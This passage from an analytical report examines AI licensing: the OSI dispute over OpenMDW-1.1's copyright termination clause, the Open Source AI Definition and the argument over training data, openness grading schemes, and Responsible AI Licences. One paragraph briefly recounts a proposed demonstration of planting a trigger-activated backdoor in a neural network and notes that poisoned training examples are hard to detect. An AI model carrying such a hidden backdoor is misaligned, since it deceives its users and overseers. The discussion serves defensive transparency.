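Chestek thought a court could read that paragraph as imposing a duty. The third paragraph grants permission subject to compliance with the agreement, so a recipient who failed to clear the rights in a model's training data might lose the licence. Dolan replied that the words only allocate risk, and that Apache 2.0 uses similar wording. Chestek cited a standard contract-drafting manual, which classes "is responsible for" as language of obligation and warns that it is confusing, and suggested "it is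 recommended that you" instead.

Dolan conceded that the drafting criticism was probably fair, but preferred to explain the meaning in the foundation's published guidance, which could also cover models already released under the existing text. That helps existing users, though a court might give the guidance little weight against the licence's own words. Chestek's change would take little effort in a later version, and the OSI's rules for new licences do not allow an ambiguity that makes a material difference.

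### Ending a licence over a copyright suit

Most of the argument was about the fifth paragraph, a defensive termination clause that ends the licence of anyone who sues claiming that the licensed material infringes their rights. Drafters first wrote such clauses to deal with patents. Without one, a company could use a program for free while suing its other users for infringing the company's patents.

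OpenMDW-1.1 ends all of a recipient's rights if they file, maintain or voluntarily join a lawsuit against anyone asserting that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless they are suing in response to a corresponding suit against them. The table compares OpenMDW-1.1 with both ModelGo licences and four OSI-approved licences.

| Licence | Lawsuits that trigger the clause | What the person suing loses |
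|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Patent claims about the licensed work | Patent rights only |
| MPL 2.0 | Patent claims | Patent and copyright permissions |
| OSL 3.0 | Patent claims against the licensor or any licensee, including counterclaims | The whole licence |
| OCLC-2.0 | Any intellectual property claim about the program against a contributor | That contributor's permissions |
| ModelGo Zero, first text | Any intellectual property claim against the licensor | The whole licence, if the licensor chooses |
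| ModelGo Zero, December 2025 | None | Nothing |
| ModelGo Attribution, December 2025 | Patent claims against the licensor | The whole licence |
| OpenMDW-1.0 | Patent claims about the model materials | The whole licence |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Patent or copyright claims about the model materials, against anyone | The whole licence |

ModelGo started with a clause covering every kind of intellectual property and ended with either a clause covering only patents or no clause, while OpenMDW's clause started with patents and was extended to copyright.

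Dolan defended the addition by arguing that a licensee should not enjoy the benefits of a licence while telling a court that the licensed material is unlawful. When Apache 2.0 came out in 2004, the realistic threat to software was a patent claim. Developers now train models on huge collections of other people's work, so the claim they expect is that the model infringes copyright. Dolan argued that a clause limited to patents would copy the form of Apache's clause without serving its purpose. Companies' lawyers had asked for the change after version 1.0, and it was based on NVIDIA's own open model licence.

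Dolan also stressed the clause's limits. Someone who sues because a particular output copies their book, without claiming that the model itself infringes, keeps the licence. So does anyone who sues in response to being sued. A plaintiff who does not use the model loses nothing under the clause, and one who does can still seek damages and an order halting the model's distribution.

The precedents support part of this. Fontana welcomed the submission but raised concerns about the clause the same day, at first thinking that MPL 2.0 ended only patent permissions. Fontana withdrew that point after a correction from Luis Villa, another lawyer on the list. So approved licences do end copyright permissions for people who sue, and OSL 3.0 goes further than OpenMDW by applying even to counterclaims. But all of these clauses are triggered by patent suits.

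The only precedent Dolan could offer for a clause triggered by a copyright suit was OCLC-2.0, a licence from a library organisation's research arm that covers any intellectual property claim. Dolan admitted to not knowing the licence well and suspected that most of the list didn't either. The OSI does not treat earlier approvals as binding, and one old, little-known licence is weak support for a new rule. Dolan later cited the Cryptographic Autonomy License as well, but Fontana objected that it too is triggered by patent suits.

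Chestek argued that a company can infringe a patent without ever having heard of it, but can infringe copyright only by copying. A patent clause therefore protects developers who may be innocent, while a copyright clause can protect someone who copied deliberately.

Chestek's example was a developer whose package is under the MIT licence, which has one condition, that copies keep the developer's notice. Suppose the package splits text into the pieces a model reads. A company puts it in a model release, removes the notice and publishes everything under OpenMDW-1.1. The developer, who uses the company's model at work, complains, and the company ignores the complaint. The developer still has a licence to use the model, because only a lawsuit triggers the clause.

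The developer then sues, claiming the release infringes copyright in the package, and immediately loses the licence to the model, its documentation and its code. The developer still owns the package, other people may still use it under the MIT licence, and the court can still award damages or stop the release. Dolan accepted this account of how the clause would work. But it means that a developer who has done nothing wrong must stop using the model to enforce the mildest condition in open-source licensing.

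Dolan's reading has an odder result than either side acknowledged. A package that keeps its MIT label is probably not part of the Model Materials, so a suit over that package alone would not trigger the clause. A company that labels other people's code correctly therefore gets little protection from the clause against their claims, but would get more if it stripped the label and included the code in its own release.

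In Dolan's view, the developer loses nothing of value, since other models are available and few people would want to keep using one they say was built on stolen work. The clause really constrains parties like the SCO Group, which claimed rights in the Linux kernel while distributing the kernel and selling licences to it. Dolan was at IBM during the SCO litigation. The clause would have applied to SCO, but it would also apply to the package's author. Dolan rejected an exception for good-faith suits because every plaintiff calls its claim legitimate.

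Chestek went too far in calling the clause "blanket immunity", because the company can still be sued and lose. But the clause makes suing more expensive, especially for people who have built something on the model, even if their claim is right. Chestek's summary was that "open source developers get exploited enough without being exploited by their own community." Chestek would accept version 1.0 if the foundation fixed the paragraph on clearing rights, so the opposition to 1.1 is essentially about the copyright trigger.

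Duan imagined a world where 99% of models carried the same licence. That would be fine with MIT or Apache 2.0, but with OpenMDW-1.1 Duan would have to give up asserting copyright, give up AI or hope that AI companies were kind. This overstates the effect of one lawsuit, because each release is a separate agreement and suing over one model leaves the licences to others intact. It is closer to the truth for programmers whose code is in many companies' training data, because they might have the same claim against most of the models they use. Duan still thought that approving one more open licence would do no harm.

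The threat of losing the licence is also weaker if no legal right protects model weights. Someone who lost it could probably keep running the weights, and would lose only the permissions for code and documentation. The clause would then have the least effect on the weights, which are the part of the release people most want to use.

Fontana also worried about the clause's scope. Model Materials can include several models, and a provider might spread them and their documentation over different websites, so a suit over one model could end the licence to papers about another. Dolan answered that the agreement covers only what the provider supplied together. Dolan rejected limiting termination to the weights, because a claimant could then sue over the weights and keep the licence to everything else. The foundation would probably advise providers to list the contents of each release to show what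 the agreement covers, but the licence does not require this.

Some of the wording is still unclear to non-lawyers. Colagioia (2026), who took part without claiming legal expertise, could not tell what made a lawsuit "corresponding" to an earlier one, and concluded that users would be relying on vendors to interpret several terms generously.

### Whether "software freedom" is a test

None of the definition's ten criteria mentions lawsuits. Dolan therefore asked the OSI to approve OpenMDW-1.1 under the definition as written, and to treat the objections as proposals to amend it. Fontana replied that software freedom was not a new standard, because the published rules already required it. One reviewer, Simon Phipps, had said outright that OpenMDW-1.1 did not provide software freedom. Fontana was unsure about Phipps's reasoning but thought they were probably seeing the same problem.

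Fontana and Dolan both rejected an easier test for AI licences. Fontana noted that OpenMDW covers code as well as weights, so if the OSI approved it, people could use it for software unrelated to AI. Dolan agreed and asked for no special treatment. Fontana might have taken a different view of a licence for weights alone.

Smith then asked those who wanted a further test to explain how it worked, apply it to ModelGo Zero, ModelGo Attribution and OpenMDW-1.1, and say how it would apply to future licences and whether it also covered licences unrelated to AI. Fontana conceded that software freedom was not an articulated test, but the OSI had used it to explain some earlier decisions.

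Dolan later quoted two replies that proposed different ways forward. Villa had complained since 2019 that the OSI had adopted a test without defining it, and blamed this for endless arguments like the one over the Cryptographic Autonomy License. Villa wanted values to play a part in review, but thought nobody at the OSI could say what this one meant. Joshua Gay, who works on open source at the engineering body IEEE, countered that the term has a standard formulation and a long history of interpretation, but that the OSI has failed to explain how it applies them. Gay suggested that the board could add a line or two of reasoning to each decision and let the meaning build up case by case, as in common law.

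Gay's proposal seems more practical, because it does not require the OSI to agree on a definition before deciding anything. But the board would have to record its reasons more consistently, because submitters can learn little from an unexplained decision. A certifier of responsible terms could face the same dispute over the word "responsible", with less shared history to draw on.

### Adoption and the position in December 2026

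Companies adopted OpenMDW without waiting for the OSI. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1 and NVIDIA's plan to use it for four model families. By the time of the submission to the OSI, NVIDIA had released 19 models under it, Arcee AI had moved six of its Trinity models to it, and Poolside had chosen it for its Laguna S 2.1 models. ByteDance, IBM and the Beijing research institute BAAI had published models under version 1.0. No project was using either ModelGo licence when Duan resubmitted them in December 2025.

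Dolan argued that the copyright clause helps make a fully permissive release viable while developers face so many copyright claims. The adoption figures suggest that some companies value the clause, but they do not show that companies need it. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, which has no such clause. The stronger argument for the clause is that NVIDIA is using OpenMDW for models it might otherwise have released under its own terms. The current version of its separate Nemotron licence, for instance, ends the licence of people who sue over outputs as well.

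The models released under OpenMDW vary widely. They include NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose name indicates 550 billion parameters, and, under the nearly identical version 1.0, a model that IBM and Britain's Hartree Centre published for mapping salt marshes. OSI approval of the licence would apply equally to both kinds of model, because the OSI's submission requirements do not cover what a model can do. Neither licence's reviewers considered whether a model was safe to release, and the OSI's procedure gave them no reason to.

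The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages for that month. Most were about OpenMDW, and the volume prompted Villa to post a reminder about etiquette. The OSI's 60-day target for deciding on OpenMDW passed on 12 October. The board was due to consider the two ModelGo licences on 24 September, nineteen months after Duan first submitted them. By early December, no decision on any of the three licences had been found.

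## The Open Source AI Definition: judging a whole system

In 2024 Merlijn Sebrechts of Ghent University volunteered to review Viking, a language model for the Nordic languages, in a forum thread under the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Initial Report on Definition Validation*. Silo AI, which made Viking, described it as open source under Apache 2.0, and Sebrechts wanted to find out how open it was. He could not have learned this from the licence alone. Apache 2.0 is on the OSI's list of approved licences, but it only covers what people may do with the files they receive, so a developer can apply it to the weights alone and keep the training code and data private.

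Ordinary software rarely has this problem, because the OSD requires the source code and anyone who downloads a program can see whether it is there. For a model, nobody had settled what counts as the source. The OSI published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024 to answer that question. OSI reviewers also check licences such as OpenMDW against the OSAID, but most of what the definition requires lies outside any licence text.

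### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative built the definition on four freedoms, which it took from the free software movement. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To do this they need the "preferred form to make modifications", which has three parts:

1. Data information, which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It covers all the data, including any the developer cannot share, and explains where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also says where to get the data that is public or that third parties supply, including for a fee.
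2. The complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system.
3. The parameters, such as the weights.

These requirements are the same whether the developer calls the release a system, a model or just weights. A company that publishes weights alone cannot call them "open source weights", because the definition also requires the code used to produce them and information about the training data. The terms may include a share-alike condition.

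The code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), while the parameters and data information need OSI-approved "terms". The OSI chose the looser word because nobody yet knows what legal mechanism, if any, is needed to make weights free. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI's set of answers to common questions, explains that developers must state explicitly that the parameters are freely available to all, which avoids waiting for a court to decide whether copyright covers weights.

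It is hard to decide whether a description of several terabytes of text is "sufficiently detailed", or whether the system a skilled person could build from it would be "substantially equivalent". The definition gives no threshold for either.

### How the OSI wrote it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began studying the question in 2022 and planned to draft a definition during 2024 and finish it in 2025. Its partners told it this was too slow, because "open source AI" might lose any clear meaning and EU regulators might write their own definition first. The OSI's board set a deadline of October 2024 and required the definition to come with examples of existing systems that met it, according to the OSI's final report on the process.

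Early in 2024, more than fifty volunteers split into four groups, each looking at one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV. They voted on which components people needed in order to use, study, modify and share that system. Training code, code for running the model, architecture, parameters and supporting libraries were rated as required, data-processing code as likely to be required, and training datasets only as "maybe required".

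The OSI set the cutoff for required components just above the datasets, so its definition did not require the data. It has said that it chose this cutoff arbitrarily, to test whether the definition would include systems that were clearly not open source, such as Llama. In the next phase, the OSI similarly hoped to include Pythia, whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States, while excluding Llama, Grok and Phi.

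Adjusting a definition until it fits clear cases is a reasonable way to work, but it only helps if people agree on the cases. Those who thought a model without its data was not open source saw no reason to leave Pythia's dataset out of the requirements. Others complained that voting was the wrong method and that the OSI had chosen the volunteers unfairly. Some companies said they never had time to agree on an official position.

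Training data was the most contentious part of the draft, so the OSI held a workshop on it in Paris on 10 and 11 October, with 18 experts from 15 countries. Their recommendations went into a separate white paper, and the OSI released the definition less than three weeks after the workshop.

### What the trial assessments found

Volunteers reviewed 13 systems whose developers described them as open. Most of the reviewers could not finish because they could not find documents showing which components were public and on what terms. Amanda Casari, who reviewed the OLMo model with a colleague at Google, reported that there was no single place to look. The two also felt unable to judge whether terms for anything other than software complied with the OSD.

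The OSI published these results:

| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass under different terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

Viking is not among the models that passed. The passes are weaker evidence than they look, because LLM360 assessed its own models and three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI. Only OLMo and T5 passed on outsiders' judgement. Most of the reviewing took place in May 2024 and used earlier drafts of the definition, so it did not test the final wording.

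The reviewers also did not test whether anyone could rebuild a system from its data information. When a forum participant asked about this, the reply was that the trial was meant to confirm it but could not, because the volunteers had been unable to find the components. The failing verdicts are better supported, since one missing component is enough to fail a system. Mixtral failed because its data-processing code had no OSI-approved licence. The OSI took that from a public list of how open various models are, without Mistral's help.

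BLOOM and StarCoder2 came from research collaborations that had published the required components. They did not meet the OSAID because their Responsible AI licences forbid specific harmful uses, and the OSAID requires that people may use a system for any purpose. BLOOM would probably have passed if BigScience had deleted those clauses, with no other change.

### Safety is outside the definition

The OSI does not claim that a system meeting the definition is safe or ethical. In its published answers, it says that the definition does not guide or enforce responsible development, which it considers a separate discussion that includes regulation. It adds that nothing in the definition stops developers from following ethical principles.

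A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results, remove personal data from the training set and still meet the Open Source AI Definition. It can also decide not to release the model. But BigScience thought that releasing a model responsibly included banning certain uses, and because of those bans its model does not qualify as open source AI.

The definition may help with safety indirectly. In the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), OSI staff argue that people building on a model need to know about its data to check it for bias, breaches of data protection law and poisoned training examples. An outside assessor would want the same information. But a developer that fully described its training data could still meet the definition even if a tenth of that data was instructions for making weapons.

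### The dispute over training data

The OSI argues against requiring the training data because models are made differently from ordinary software. Programmers write the Linux kernel line by line, and anyone with the source can rebuild it reliably. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, and even its developer may be unable to repeat the process exactly. The OSI concludes that training data is not source code, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need it.

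Its other argument is that developers cannot legally share some training data. A hospital's patients may agree to let researchers train on their records but not publish them. EU copyright law lets developers train on some protected works without letting them share copies, and a work in the public domain in one country may still be under copyright in another. The OSI says that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

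The OSI sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, say where to find public data, and say where to get data from third parties, including for a fee. If they cannot share data, they must describe it in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

The OSI's published answers include a duty to share open data, but the definition requires only information about the data. A developer that trained on freely shareable text and published a full description, but not the text, could argue that it had met the definition as written. The 2025 report is closer to the published answers, since it allows a description in place of the data only when distribution isn't possible. The OSI could resolve the discrepancy by adding a sentence to the definition.

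The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which wrote the original four freedoms, does not accept the legal argument. According to FOSS Force, it holds that a machine-learning application is not free unless all its training data is. In its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, the FSF agrees with the OSI that the non-software parts of such an application have no equivalent of source code. But it still calls for free training data, so that users can retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust an existing one. The FSF had not finished its criteria at that point. It also opposes use restrictions. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the FSF considers the Responsible AI Licences unethical as well as nonfree.

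The OSI widened the definition so that systems trained on medical data, and other hard cases, could qualify. The FSF accepts that using a nonfree application trained on such data may be ethically excusable, but it still doesn't call the application free. The FSF's approach seems cleaner because it keeps a single meaning for "free", but it would also leave the developer of a medical model with less to gain from publishing everything it legally could.

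Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected to the definition on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy three days after its release. (This is the Bradley Kuhn of the OSI's disputed 2025 election, and he announced his candidacy in the post.) He complained that the public cannot reproduce the scientific work behind a system that meets the definition. He blamed the OSI's decision not to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, which gave companies already in the market influence over the result.

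Kühn thought that freely licensed training data was the ideal but wasn't sure that it was the only acceptable arrangement, and he expected that finding an answer would take at least a decade. The OSD, by comparison, was written after people had shared free software for many years. Kühn wanted the OSI to withdraw the AI definition and republish it as recommendations. He warned that this would become harder with time, because once organisations relied on the label, the OSI could hardly take it away from systems that already had it.

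The OSI replies that the OSD doesn't require reproducibility either. It requires the source code, which lets people work towards reproducible builds if they want them, and data information is meant to do the same for AI. This argument is persuasive for a model trained on public data that a skilled person could collect again, but much less so for one trained on private data, because nobody outside the company could repeat the work.

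Debian's objection matters because the OSI adapted the OSD from Debian's guidelines. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had been in the OSI's Llama 2 group, proposed that a model under a free licence does not meet those guidelines if it comes without its original training data or program. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would bar such a model from "main", the part of the archive that makes up the Debian system. Eight developers seconded the proposal.

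Zhou withdrew it the next month. In Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he explained that the community was not ready to vote, that people with other views had had too little time to prepare competing options, and that nobody knew how many existing packages the rule would affect. Finding out would require searching the whole archive for files that might be models. The proposal therefore produced no official Debian position, although critics of the OSAID within Debian are sometimes cited as if they spoke for the project.

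Zhou also makes a practical argument in his message that does not depend on what "source" means. He planned to show, on a Raspberry Pi, how to plant a backdoor in a neural network, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. He then wanted to ask how anyone would repair the network with only its matrices of numbers to edit. The OSAID requires more than the matrices, but an honest description of a huge dataset could easily omit a few poisoned examples. Someone with the actual data would at least have a chance of finding them.

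The two sides might be closer on this than they seem. The OSI itself reports that by 2025 Ai2 was training OLMo models entirely on open datasets and EleutherAI had released a large open dataset, the Common Pile. A definition that required the data would therefore no longer exclude every model, though it would still exclude most models and nearly all medical ones.

### One judgement per system

The OSAID applies to whole releases, so somebody has to decide whether each one meets it. In 2024, members of the OSI's forum discussed who might do this in a thread called *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*.

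One participant expected most developers to certify themselves by filling in a short form listing each component and its licence. The completed forms would make up a public register. An independent judge would be needed only when two parties disagreed about a term such as "substantially equivalent". Another participant expected people to bring those disputes to the OSI, as they always had with licences, but pointed out that there are far more systems than licences.

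Josh Berkus thought volunteers could not do the work. He had once helped certify computer systems for a set of performance benchmarks. Each system took 10 to 30 hours and usually consisted of two to ten machines. He estimated that a large AI system would take weeks, and concluded that the OSI would need full-time paid staff. At two weeks each, the 68 models in RedMonk's 2026 survey would take one reviewer more than two and a half years, and most would be obsolete by then.

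In the discussion summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Shuji Sado said the label would be worth more than "open source" had been in the 1990s, so the disputes would be worse. He thought the OSI would need technical help from the machine-learning community and perhaps a neutral monitor. Others in the thread pointed out that the EU AI Act exempts open-source systems from some requirements, which gives companies a reason to overstate their openness in a self-declaration. A self-declaration form also doesn't help with developers who won't fill it in. In the discussion of the trial results, participants predicted that Meta, Mistral and xAI would ignore such a form and keep calling their models open source.

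The OSI decided not to certify systems. Its final report gives the difficulty of the trial as a reason to keep certifying licences instead, and its published answers describe the trial results as "not certifications of any kind". The OSI compares this to software, where it has never reviewed individual projects. The comparison is imperfect because a software project is open source if it uses an approved licence and publishes its source, and users can check both themselves. The OSI's volunteers, with a checklist and several weeks, mostly could not complete the equivalent check for a model.

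Open Future, a think tank that welcomed the definition, argues in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* that a compliance process has to cover individual systems as well as licences. Nobody runs such a process for the OSAID today. The OSI approves the terms, and the developer decides whether the system meets the rest of the definition.

### Grades instead of a pass mark

Other schemes avoid a single pass or fail. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework is the most detailed of them, and the OSI borrowed its list of components when drafting the OSAID. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, set out three classes, each including everything in the one below it:

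- Class III, Open Model, needs the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and cards describing the model and its data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, Open Science, adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that processed them, and copies of the weights saved during training.

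The framework grades releases only on completeness. Every required component must be under an open licence, so a model with a use restriction gets no class. White and colleagues classify BLOOM as "source-available" because of its Responsible AI licence, and GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model, as open because it uses Apache 2.0. They prefer open-data licences for weights, which they regard as data, but accept any licence or none for training datasets.

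The framework's classes do not match the OSAID's requirements. A Class II model can fail the OSAID because it lacks data-processing code, which the framework requires only for Class I. Mixtral failed the OSAID for this reason. A model that passes the OSAID can still miss Class I because its developer cannot share the data.

The framework has no central authority. Developers list their components in a standard file, choose a class and display a badge. The online Model Openness Tool works out the class from the licences the developer selects from menus. Anyone who thinks a model is misrepresented can file a dispute. White and colleagues accept that this relies on honesty, and they describe damage to the developer's reputation as the penalty for cheating. When the Linux Foundation launched the tool in June 2024, it had not yet found a model that met the top class, according to The Stack's *Linux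 Foundation tool reveals the truth about "open" AI models* (2024).

White and colleagues hope to make openness a core part of responsible AI research, but their framework leaves out safety, bias and adversarial testing. Developers must publish evaluation results, but these need not cover toxicity or fairness, so a model with excellent coding scores and no safety tests can reach Class I.

OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, thinks component-by-component measures like this one are probably better. Its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the OSAID "did not gain support". That is too strong, because the G7 ministers had largely adopted the OSAID's criteria two months earlier, and their description of data information follows the OSI's almost word for word.

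The G7 ministers did not adopt the OSI's definition whole. Their non-binding statement treats openness as a spectrum, whereas the OSI's Stefano Maffulli had argued in 2025 that a system either is open source or is not. The statement's four labels, from the top down, are "Open Source AI with Open Data", "Open Source AI", "Open Weights AI" and "Weights Available AI". For the second label, developers must publish the training data, and may substitute a description only if sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. The OSI acknowledges that this is stricter than its own definition. On this point, the ministers gave the critics part of what they had wanted but not got from the OSI.

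| Standard | Training data | Effect of a use restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | Detailed description | Fails | The developer, using terms the OSI has approved |
| Model Openness Framework, Classes III and II | Summary card | No class | The developer, with an online tool |
| Model Openness Framework, Class I | Full datasets, under any licence or none | No class | The developer, with an online tool |
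| G7 "Open Source AI" | Full data, or a description where sharing is impossible | Drops to "Weights Available" | Whoever uses the label |
| G7 "Open Source AI with Open Data" | Full data | Drops to "Weights Available" | Whoever uses the label |

The G7 ministers ask anyone who describes a model as open to state at least which components are available and whether restrictions apply. A buyer can use that information more easily than a label alone. But the ministers' own labels give a lot of weight to the licence. BLOOM would be labelled "Weights Available AI", even though its makers published the code and data information that the OSAID requires. A model would get the same label if its developer published only the weights and the code to run them, under terms that banned commercial use.

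## Responsible AI Licences: use restrictions without an approving body

BLOOM did not meet the OSI's definition because its licence included clauses that its makers considered the responsible part of the release. They used a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), a type of licence that forbids named harmful uses of AI material and requires recipients to pass the prohibitions on. Tens of thousands of models use a RAIL. The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group founded in 2019, promotes these licences, but nobody approves them.

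*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) made the case for putting use restrictions in AI licences. Companies publish ethical guidelines for AI, but no outsider enforces them. Governments can enforce laws but take years to pass them. A developer can attach a licence immediately and sue anyone who breaks it. Developers also know things about their own systems that legislators do not. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a translation model with a high error rate, which may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical or legal documents. A general law could hardly make that distinction for each model.

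Contractor and colleagues wanted developers to write restrictions based on their own view of how others should use their systems. This appeals to developers, but it gives an outside judge no common standard to apply. *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) reproduces one of their sample clauses, which bans using the technology to spread "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a campaign leaflet was propaganda. The clause also requires a licensee who discovers that this is happening by accident to take countermeasures.

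### How BigScience OpenRAIL-M works

BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, adapted BLOOM's licence in August 2022 into a general one called OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can use. It grants broad permission, modelled on permissive open-source licences, but forbids a list of uses and requires anyone who shares the model to pass those restrictions on.

Under the BigScience licence (2022), every contributor grants recipients a free, worldwide copyright licence to copy, adapt and distribute the model and its accompanying code, along with a patent licence. Commercial use is allowed.

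An attachment lists thirteen restrictions. Several cover conduct that many countries already punish, such as exploiting minors, defaming people and discriminating on legally protected grounds. The first forbids breaking any applicable law, the kind of clause that OSI reviewers made ModelGo's author remove. Others prohibit uses that may be lawful. Users may not use the model to "provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", or to impersonate others without their consent. They also may not publish machine-generated content without disclosing that a machine made it.

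Anyone who passes on the model, including by offering it as an online service, must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs it, and must tell recipients about them. The duty also covers derivatives, which the licence defines to include a new model trained on the original's outputs to perform like it. The duty does not cover the accompanying code.

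The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that adapts a model for a commercial chatbot. The company can sell its version under its own commercial licence, but that licence must include the model's use restrictions. A customer who adapts and resells the chatbot must include them too.

The licence's copyright permission is "irrevocable", and no clause expressly ends it for someone who breaks the use restrictions. A licensor would have to rely on the words "subject to the terms and conditions". The later version from BigCode, the project that made StarCoder, fills this gap by making compliance with the restrictions "a condition to the grants". That makes it easier to argue that a forbidden use infringes copyright, if copyright protects the weights at all.

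BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, and asked users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". In an essay on the website of the software company Sonar, Luis Villa, a lawyer who later took part in the OpenMDW debate, called this in some ways the most radical clause in the RAIL family. He thought many companies would object more to a third party controlling their running systems than to the ethical rules.

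According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience intended the duty to update for critical failures that could cause harm, so that users would move to a corrected version. Users feared having to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse. A later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the duty, and BigCode planned to do the same. The complaint was fair, but a clause limited to dangerous faults would have resolved it. Without any such clause, a licensor who finds a serious fault can only ask people to stop using the old version.

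### What counts as a RAIL

By 2022 Meta was releasing models under licences that could also be considered RAILs, so the RAIL Initiative needed to define the term, according to an article at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* proposed a naming convention under which a RAIL must restrict certain applications of the licensed material and require everyone downstream to keep at least the same restrictions.

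A RAIL has the prefix "Open" if the material is free of charge and recipients may relicense it, and anything they derive from it, on whatever other terms they like. Letters at the end of the name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. An OpenRAIL-M restricts only the model, and a RAIL-MS restricts both the model and its source code.

The convention defines a licence's form. It has no minimum list of forbidden uses and no rule about how clear or serious they must be. A licence that banned one trivial use would qualify if it required recipients to pass the ban on. Crockford's sentence about good and evil would arguably also qualify, because the MIT terms around it require every copy to include them.

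Licences with nearly the same name can therefore differ on important points. Stability AI and its academic partners adapted BigScience's text for the image generator Stable Diffusion and called the result CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. They deleted two restrictions that are among the most relevant to an image generator, the duty to disclose machine-generated content and the ban on impersonation, which mentions deepfakes by name. The RAIL Initiative describes OpenRAIL++-M as a blank template in which users fill in the restrictions they choose.

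The table sets the initiative's arrangements beside the OSI's.

| Part of a certification scheme | OSI | RAIL Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Ten criteria, plus rules for new licences | Two requirements for the name |
| Review | Public discussion, committee, board vote | None; the licensor judges its own text |
| Register | List of approved licences | Sample licences, and a log of those made with its online tool |
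| Protected mark | "OSI Approved Open Source License" | None claimed in the naming convention |
| Sanction | Notice, then a possible trademark complaint | None set out |

There is no record of the initiative approving or refusing a licence, and its guidance describes no way to submit one. Other people or organisations govern six of the eight RAILs it lists as available. The initiative tells licensors that they can choose the restrictions. Users who have fixed the fault that led to a restriction can ask the licensor for separate permission. This is the only case-by-case approval in the system, and it works only while the licensor still responds to requests.

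Without a reviewer, even the RAIL Initiative's own labels can be inconsistent. In April 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that runs one of the field's main conferences, announced that authors could release code and models from accepted papers under an AI Pubs RAIL licence. AAAI's *RAIL License* (2023) describes the terms as permitting free and open access, and the RAIL Initiative lists the licences as "AIPubs OpenRAIL". But McDuff and colleagues, several of whom wrote the naming convention, report that the licence allows research use only, and that OpenRAILs avoid such limits. Either the name or the research-only restriction is therefore wrong, and a reviewer would probably have questioned the mismatch.

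AAAI offered the licence as an option, and its announcement mentions no check on whether authors' restrictions suit their models. A conference could add this check with little extra work, since reviewers already read the papers.

### How widely developers use them

McDuff and colleagues collected data on 174,163 model repositories that listed a licence on Hugging Face in January 2024. Apache 2.0 accounted for 38.1% and RAILs for 24.0%, ahead of MIT at 17.5%. The number of repositories under RAILs had risen from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache 2.0, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

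Image generators made up the largest group because of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who published an adapted version had to keep its restrictions, so much of the growth came from a few prominent releases and the models derived from them. The count is a better measure of how well the pass-on duty spread the restrictions than of how many developers chose them. It also omits models that people reposted without the restrictions, ignoring that duty. Henderson and Lemley say this happens regularly.

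The researchers also interviewed four developers, for 30 minutes each, who had released projects under such licences in the previous two years. All four had been torn between wanting to share their work and worrying about how it would be used. One said that licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". Another had avoided altering an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart. The interviews explain why people adopt these licences, but not why others decline, because everyone interviewed had adopted one.

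*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest count found. It covers 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAILs accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. This time, every licence with use restrictions counted as a RAIL, including Meta's and Google's own.

Adding the Llama 2 repositories for a fairer comparison raises the 2024 share to about 26%. The share still roughly halved, even though the number of models under these licences grew from about 45,000 to nearly 80,000. The researchers describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share.

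Some developers have switched between licences with and without use restrictions. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open-source licence and back. Ai2 dropped the use restrictions on Dolma, its training dataset, and could then release the OLMo models trained on it under Apache 2.0.

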